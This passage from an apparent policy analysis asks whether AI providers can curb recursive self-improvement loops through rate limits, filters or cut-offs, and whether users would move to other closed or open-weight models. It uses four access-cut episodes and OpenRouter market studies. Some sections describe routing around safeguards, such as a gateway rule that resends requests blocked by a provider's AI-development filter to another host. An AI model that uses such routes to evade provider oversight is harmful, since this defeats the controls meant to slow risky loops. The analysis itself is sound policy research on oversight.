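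For most people who lose access to a closed model, a hosted open-weight service is the natural first alternative. Self-hosting makes more sense for self-training loops, which need to change the weights, and for users who already have the hardware or want to keep their work private.

### Why limits cannot single out loops

A provider could deliberately set a limit low enough to obstruct loops. At 50,000 tokens a minute, the example loop would take a month instead of a day. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion might consider that delay worthwhile because it gives other people more time to notice a problem.

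The same limit would restrict ordinary programmers. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents reached roughly $600 by late August 2026. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices and the example's mix of tokens, $600 buys about 280 million tokens. A limit of 50,000 tokens a minute allows 24 million in an eight-hour day, so it would cut such a researcher's token use by more than 90%. The entire loop on Astra costs about as much as that researcher spends in nine days.

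OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users, and they work on AI. But professional developers elsewhere also leave agents running for hours, and their traffic looks like a loop's, with long prompts, repeated files, test results and few pauses. A provider that limited usage by volume alone would therefore slow down many of its best customers.

Limits based on spending also affect the wrong people if the aim is safety. They are strictest for new and small customers and loosen as customers spend more. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets large companies buy capacity beyond their normal rate limits. As a result, a student with a harmless project has to wait for capacity that a well-funded laboratory can buy.

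The user can also work around a limit without breaking any rule by sending some tasks to a cheaper model with its own allowance, or to another provider. Cable recommends software called a gateway, which automatically sends a request to a second provider when the first returns a rate-limit error. Companies use gateways to keep their products running, and a gateway would do the same for a loop. The user would have to add a rule to the gateway for requests blocked by Anthropic's filter on AI development, since those do not register as errors.

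### Could hosted services become a chokepoint?

If many loops moved to hosted open-weight services, every request and answer would pass through the hosting companies' servers, so these companies would see what closed providers see now. They could also check identities, filter requests and close accounts. They therefore meet one of the three conditions for a chokepoint, which is being able to see the loops and stop them.

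They don't meet the other two at present. Any company with enough processors can run the same weights, so a user whom one host rejects can get the identical model from another. Closed providers have an advantage here, because a user who leaves one usually has to accept a different model. A filter adopted by nine hosts out of ten would inconvenience users, but it wouldn't stop anyone willing to open an account with the tenth. The smaller models also run at home, without a host.

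Most hobbyists would depend on a host to run the largest open-weight models. Qwen3.8 2.4T, for example, needs at least 18 server processors even when compressed, which would cost $54 an hour at the assumed rent, or about $2,600 for a weekend. A university could afford this occasionally. If the best open-weight models keep growing faster than the memory of home computers, hosts will matter more to anyone who wants a near-frontier model.

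Moonshot and Alibaba have some influence over those hosts, because large hosts need the developer's agreement to sell access to Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 2.4T. Either company could in principle make identity checks or filters a condition of that agreement. But small hosts are exempt, and many other open-weight models have licences with no such rule.

A government could do more than the developers, because it could impose the same duties on every host in its territory. Those duties would still not cover hosts abroad or companies that rent out processors without knowing which models their customers run. To cover them, the government would need rules for rented computing power that applied to small customers as well as large ones. The identity checks that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 came close to this, but only for foreign customers.

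## What users did when access was cut

Prices and test scores show which substitutes a blocked user could choose, but the share of blocked loops that continue elsewhere (s in the earlier formula) depends on what users actually choose. Researchers can study these choices through natural experiments, which are events that change conditions for some people for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. Four decisions by AI companies come close to being natural experiments, though none targeted self-improvement loops.

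| Decision | What users would lose | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks China, July 2024 | API access from mainland China and other unsupported regions | About two weeks | The block took effect |
| Anthropic restricts outside agent tools, April 2026 | Use of a flat-fee subscription in tools such as OpenClaw | About a day | The restriction took effect, but users could still pay by the token |
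| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's best public model | None | Anthropic restored it on July 1 |
| OpenAI gives notice to Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI's models inside a code editor | 76 days | OpenAI postponed the cut-off, then cancelled it |

### China and OpenClaw

OpenAI had never offered its API in mainland China, but developers there reached it through proxies and resellers. In late June 2024, the company emailed users that it would block traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were offering free tokens and help switching to their services. Baidu's offer included 50 million tokens, enough to run *autoresearch* for about three nights but only 2% of what the larger example loop in the previous section would need.

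These offers were advertisements, so they show that rivals expected customers to move and thought moving would be easy, but not how many customers accepted. They also don't show a move to open weights, because Baidu's Ernie was a closed model at the time. Some businesses could keep using OpenAI's models through Azure, because Microsoft continued selling access to eligible Chinese customers.

Others got around the restrictions. OpenAI's complaint in 2026 about people linked to DeepSeek, and Anthropic's about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, suggest that well-funded labs still wanted American closed models long after Chinese companies had good models of their own. Alibaba and DeepSeek were already releasing open-weight models before July 2024, so the block may not explain the later success of Chinese open-weight models.

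OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model act on a person's computer and answer their messages, often around the clock. Many people ran it on a Claude subscription until April 4, 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agent tools. They could keep using the same model at a higher price, either with an API key or by buying extra usage.

This is the closest of the four cases to a hobbyist's loop, because it affected people who ran agents unattended on a flat fee. One of the heaviest users, the $200 subscriber mentioned earlier, used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model and would have paid at least fifty times as much by the token. OpenAI was an obvious alternative because it let people use ChatGPT subscriptions in some outside tools. Angry users complained on social media, but people who quietly paid more or gave up had little reason to post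 about it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 looks most like a proper experiment because it came without warning, applied to everyone and had nothing to do with how most customers used the model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic disabled both models for every user the same day.

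According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order covered even the foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including American citizens, saying it could not comply any other way. Presumably it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, since it had asked only some of them for a passport.

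The order named two models, so customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which many had been using the week before. This was easier than changing companies because they kept the same account and code and changed only the model's name. After three days, few people had built anything that depended on Fable 5, so the episode is a poor guide to what happens when a provider withdraws a model that people have relied on for a year.

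Losing access would still have disrupted anyone whose loop was running. A researcher who had started on June 10 could wait for an unknown period or continue on Opus 4.8. But after a switch, the loop would be comparing scores from two different models, and a new version of the scaffold might look worse only because a weaker model was using it. To be safe, the researcher would have to retest the best earlier versions on Opus 4.8.

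Users who waited for access to return still had a problem. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned on Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Some users soon complained that the model was worse and more restrictive about code. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would fall back to Opus 4.8 and promised to distinguish better between misuse and legitimate requests. Scores from before June 12 were therefore not strictly comparable with scores from July, even though the model had the same name.

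After the suspension, an analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told businesses that they might need open models they could own, or else should avoid the newest models. This advice doesn't show that anyone switched. The same article lists other models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could find the same software vulnerabilities, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. A user who wanted only that ability could have used Kimi K2.7 instead, but the test covered one narrow task.

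Daily usage figures could show whether customers went to Opus 4.8, to OpenAI or to open-weight models during those 19 days, and whether they came back. The usage studies discussed below all end before June 2026.

### The Cursor cut-off that never came

Users of the code editor Cursor can choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date.

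OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company is withdrawing its models because it is not confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. OpenAI pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk admitted that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's output. The dispute thus began with distillation by a competitor, but ordinary programmers were about to lose access.

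Those programmers had three alternatives, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes:

- They could enter their own OpenAI API key in Cursor and pay OpenAI by the token.
- They could install OpenAI's Codex as an extension inside the editor.
- They could choose another model in Cursor, such as Claude or one of Cursor's own.

The first option, a personal key, would work for chat and for agents that the user starts by hand, but not for Cursor's background agents, automations, command-line program or software development kit. Someone running a self-improvement loop overnight would use those features. The loop's owner would have had to move it out of Cursor and call OpenAI's API directly, or change models.

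Personal keys would also have given OpenAI a better view of its users. Each programmer would have had an OpenAI account and accepted OpenAI's terms, so the company could have banned one person without cutting off the rest.

In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. If so, most of Cursor's users would barely have noticed the change. But Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and the traffic figure doesn't show how many people used OpenAI's models for one important step and something cheaper for everything else. Anthropic saw an opportunity, and its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

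On November 12, the day access was due to end, OpenAI extended it without naming a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how people may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about the motive, such as OpenAI's wish for more revenue before its stock-market listing.

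OpenAI cancelled its plan to cut off Cursor, so the case cannot show where people go when they lose a model. The plan did include a smaller restriction, announced in August, that Cursor would get no future models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now has the whole GPT-6 family. Its users therefore apparently had to wait about three months for the newest models, unless they used their own API keys. The reversal also suggests that cutting off a popular tool hurts the provider, which gives the tool's maker bargaining power that a hobbyist with one account lacks.

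### How much people use open-weight models

None of the four cases has a good count of where users went, so the next best evidence is how people choose models when access hasn't been cut. Most of that evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of closed and open-weight models through one API. Customers can switch models by changing the model's name in a request, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes.

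*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these figures with data from Microsoft Azure. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), which appears to be a supervised student paper, studies a later period. Nagle and Yue (2025) also use OpenRouter's data.

| Study | Period | Open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens |
|---|---|---|
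| Demirer and colleagues | January 2025 | About 25% |
| Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% |
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% |
| Lisk | August 2025 to February 2026 | 25% |
| Nagle and Yue | Monthly average, in a draft of November 2025 | About 20% |

The August peak is somewhat uncertain because Demirer and colleagues say in their paper's introduction that the share stayed below 30% throughout. They attribute the later decline to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1. These figures don't cover the stronger open-weight models that appeared after February 2026, such as Kimi K3, so the current share may well be different.

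Open-weight models have this modest share even though they are far cheaper. Demirer and colleagues estimate that they cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark results. Nagle and Yue find that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average but process about 80% of the tokens. If those averages held for every token, closed models would receive about 96% of the money (0.8 × 6 ÷ (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1)).

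Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The benchmarks may miss abilities that customers value, or customers may discount open-weight models because of weaker brands, worries about privacy or a lack of support. A blocked user who had avoided open-weight models out of unfamiliarity may find that they work well, while one who had tested them and found them worse would have to switch to a model that does the work less well.

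### Whether users switch when prices change

Economists use elasticities to measure how users respond when one particular model becomes less attractive, which an average share does not show. The own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's use when its price rises by 1%, and the cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in a rival product's use after the same price rise.

Lisk tested whether customers treat closed and open-weight models as one market or two. Individual models rarely change price, so he combined each company's models into products such as "flagship" or "value" and followed 20 of these products for 27 weeks. He found that when one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group (closed or open-weight) increases by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group increases by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about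 15 times the second, with a 95% interval from 10 to 49.

His model can also give a rough prediction for a cut-off. It has a parameter, σ, that measures how strongly people stay within their group when they switch. At 0 they ignore the groups, and at 1 they never leave their own. Lisk estimates σ at 0.78. Suppose a closed product with a share w of all closed usage disappears. In a model of this kind, the closed group's attraction then shrinks by this factor:

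**(1 − w)^(1 − σ)**

If w is 0.2, the factor is 0.8^0.22, or about 0.95. Multiplying the closed group's share by this factor, and then scaling all the shares so that they add up to 100% again, gives the following result:

| Where the usage is | Before | After | Share of the lost product's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The withdrawn closed product | 7.9% | 0% | |
| Other closed products | 31.5% | 38.2% | 85% |
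| Open-weight products | 10.7% | 10.9% | 3% |
| Anywhere else | 50.0% | 51.0% | 12% |

On these numbers, nearly all the displaced usage goes to another closed product. Even if σ were 0, only about 12% would go to open-weight products, because they start with a small share.

The prediction depends on three assumptions. Lisk could not observe usage outside OpenRouter, so he assumed it was as large as usage inside, which is where the 50% comes from. "Anywhere else" therefore includes people who buy directly from a provider, run a model at home or stop altogether. He also assumed that σ, which he estimated from choices customers made freely, applies to people a provider has blocked, who may be more willing to try something new. Finally, the calculation assumes that every other closed product is still available. If all closed providers refused the same kind of work, the 85% would have to go somewhere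 else.

#### How sensitive users are to price

Three estimates of price sensitivity look contradictory at first:

| Study | Effect of a 10% price change on use | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | 0.5% to 0.7% | Different models |
| Lisk | About 8% | Each company's groups of models over time |
| Demirer and colleagues | Slightly over 10% | The same model at different hosts |

*State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, compares cheap models with expensive ones. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price. This problem affects Lisk's estimate less, but his estimate rises to 11% if he assumes a smaller market outside OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem best, because they use day-to-day price changes among companies that sell the same model.

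The result is surprisingly low for hosts serving identical weights. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, a host that cut its price slightly would attract almost all the traffic. Few people seem to switch hosts just to save a little money. Some customers evidently care about speed or reliability, or don't check prices every day.

These figures apply best to the OpenClaw case, where the price rose but the model stayed available. They still cannot predict the effect of a fifty-fold increase, because they come from much smaller changes. They are even less useful for predicting whether people move after a ban, since someone who ignores a 10% price rise has to respond when access ends.

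#### What new releases show about loyalty

The release of a new model is also a natural experiment, but it adds an option instead of removing one. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took usage from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. Many of these customers wanted a Claude model and took the best one. If Anthropic withdrew the newest Sonnet, they might well go back to the previous one, as Fable 5's users were able to do in June.

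However, customers do switch models. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed that February. Programmers on OpenRouter moved to each new version of Claude soon after its release, but many also took up Grok Code Fast 1, from a different company, when it appeared in August 2025. Use of other models did not drop immediately, but the market was growing so fast that Google and Anthropic still lost share. Users can start new work on a new model while leaving old projects where they are, so a hobbyist who starts a new loop every month has many chances to switch.

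### What the usage figures leave out

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. These customers therefore resemble people who build self-improvement loops more than the average ChatGPT user does. But OpenRouter's token usage can't be separated into self-improvement loops and other programming.

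OpenRouter's figures also omit two large groups of users. People who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use closed models almost by definition, so omitting them overstates the open-weight share, while omitting people who run open-weight models on their own hardware understates it. Nobody can tell from OpenRouter's data which error is larger. The figures also exclude subscriptions such as Claude Code's, which many hobbyists prefer.

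OpenRouter's customers may also switch models more readily than other people, because the company sells easy switching. Lisk's finding that even they mostly stay within the closed or the open-weight group is therefore stronger evidence of a divide than it would be for ordinary API customers. The Azure data, which come from more established firms, are consistent with this. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their usage. Since OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, a firm's second model often came from the same developer as its first.

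All these studies count tokens rather than people. If one company moves a large application from Claude to DeepSeek, the open-weight share rises as much as if thousands of hobbyists had moved their loops.

### Where a blocked user is likely to go

Of the moves users could make, switching to another closed provider has the best support from the market studies. Lisk's estimates favour it by a wide margin, and in the Cursor episode it took little effort because Claude was already in the same menu. If a provider has withdrawn only its newest model, switching to one of its older models may be even more convenient. The evidence is fairly good on where people move, but it comes from one small marketplace in a period when nobody was blocked.

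**Moving to a hosted open-weight service** is clearly practical, since a large minority of OpenRouter's usage is already there. The number of companies that run models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models. The evidence that people choose these services because a provider blocked them is weak, mainly rivals' promotions and analysts' advice.

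People who run loops may be more likely to make this move. A loop uses far more tokens than a person typing questions, so a discount of nearly 90% saves more money. Unlike an ordinary price rise, a ban on AI development would also give them a reason to prefer a model without such rules. On the other hand, OpenRouter's customers choose the most capable models for programming, with an average index score of 0.51 compared with 0.32 for translation.

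**To self-hosting.** None of the four cases shows a measurable move to self-hosting, and the market data could not have shown one, because a person who stops buying tokens after buying a graphics card looks the same in that data as a person who has lost interest. Download counts would not help much, because many people try a model once and delete it. The experiments and cost estimates described earlier show that self-hosting is possible for small loops, but any estimate of how many blocked users would do it is close to a guess.

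The share of blocked loops that continue, s, is the sum of all three moves, so it could be high even if hardly anyone chose open weights. It also depends on how widely providers apply a restriction. When only Anthropic filters requests about AI development, a user can move to another closed provider that allows them. The usage studies provide a lot of evidence about this situation but almost none about one in which every closed provider has the same filter.

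People who build loops can also switch models more easily than the average customer. Most of them can program, and their scaffold often has the model's name in a settings file. A hobbyist can try a new model in an evening and switch back the next day if it fails, while a company with a customer-service system has to test one for weeks before switching. Hobbyists are therefore more likely to continue than the firms in the Azure data, though perhaps also more likely to abandon the project, since nobody is paying for it.

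### Why some users stay

Many customers already accept a weaker model in return for a lower price or a faster answer, even though better performance is the most obvious reason to stay with a closed model. In December 2025, 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, when the best model scored over 0.7. A loop's owner can make the same trade only if the loop still finds improvements with a weaker model.

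Tools also make it harder for users to leave a provider. A programmer who works in Claude Code or Codex has saved instructions, permissions and habits that suit the tool, and the tool suits its maker's models. Because Cursor limits the use of personal keys, a user can keep access to a model there and still lose the features built around it. In a scaffold loop, this dependence can grow as the loop runs, because the agent adapts its prompts and tools to one model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds gave mixed results on other models, so an owner who switches would have to test the scaffold on the new model to know how much of the improvement remains.

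Habit and paperwork also discourage users from switching providers. A university may have approved one provider's data rules, or hold research credits that can't be used elsewhere. A professor with $50,000 in Anthropic credits has a strong reason to rewrite a blocked request before looking for another model.

Some academics cannot switch because they are studying the closed model itself. The experiments on what Claude Opus 5 builds when it improves its own code, mentioned at the start, would answer a different question if run on Qwen. Safety researchers who want to know whether a new closed model can improve its own scaffold faster than the last one did also need that model, as does anyone trying to reproduce a published result on the original model. If the provider blocks these researchers, they can buy access to the same model through a cloud company that allows the work, ask the provider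 for an exception, or give up the study.
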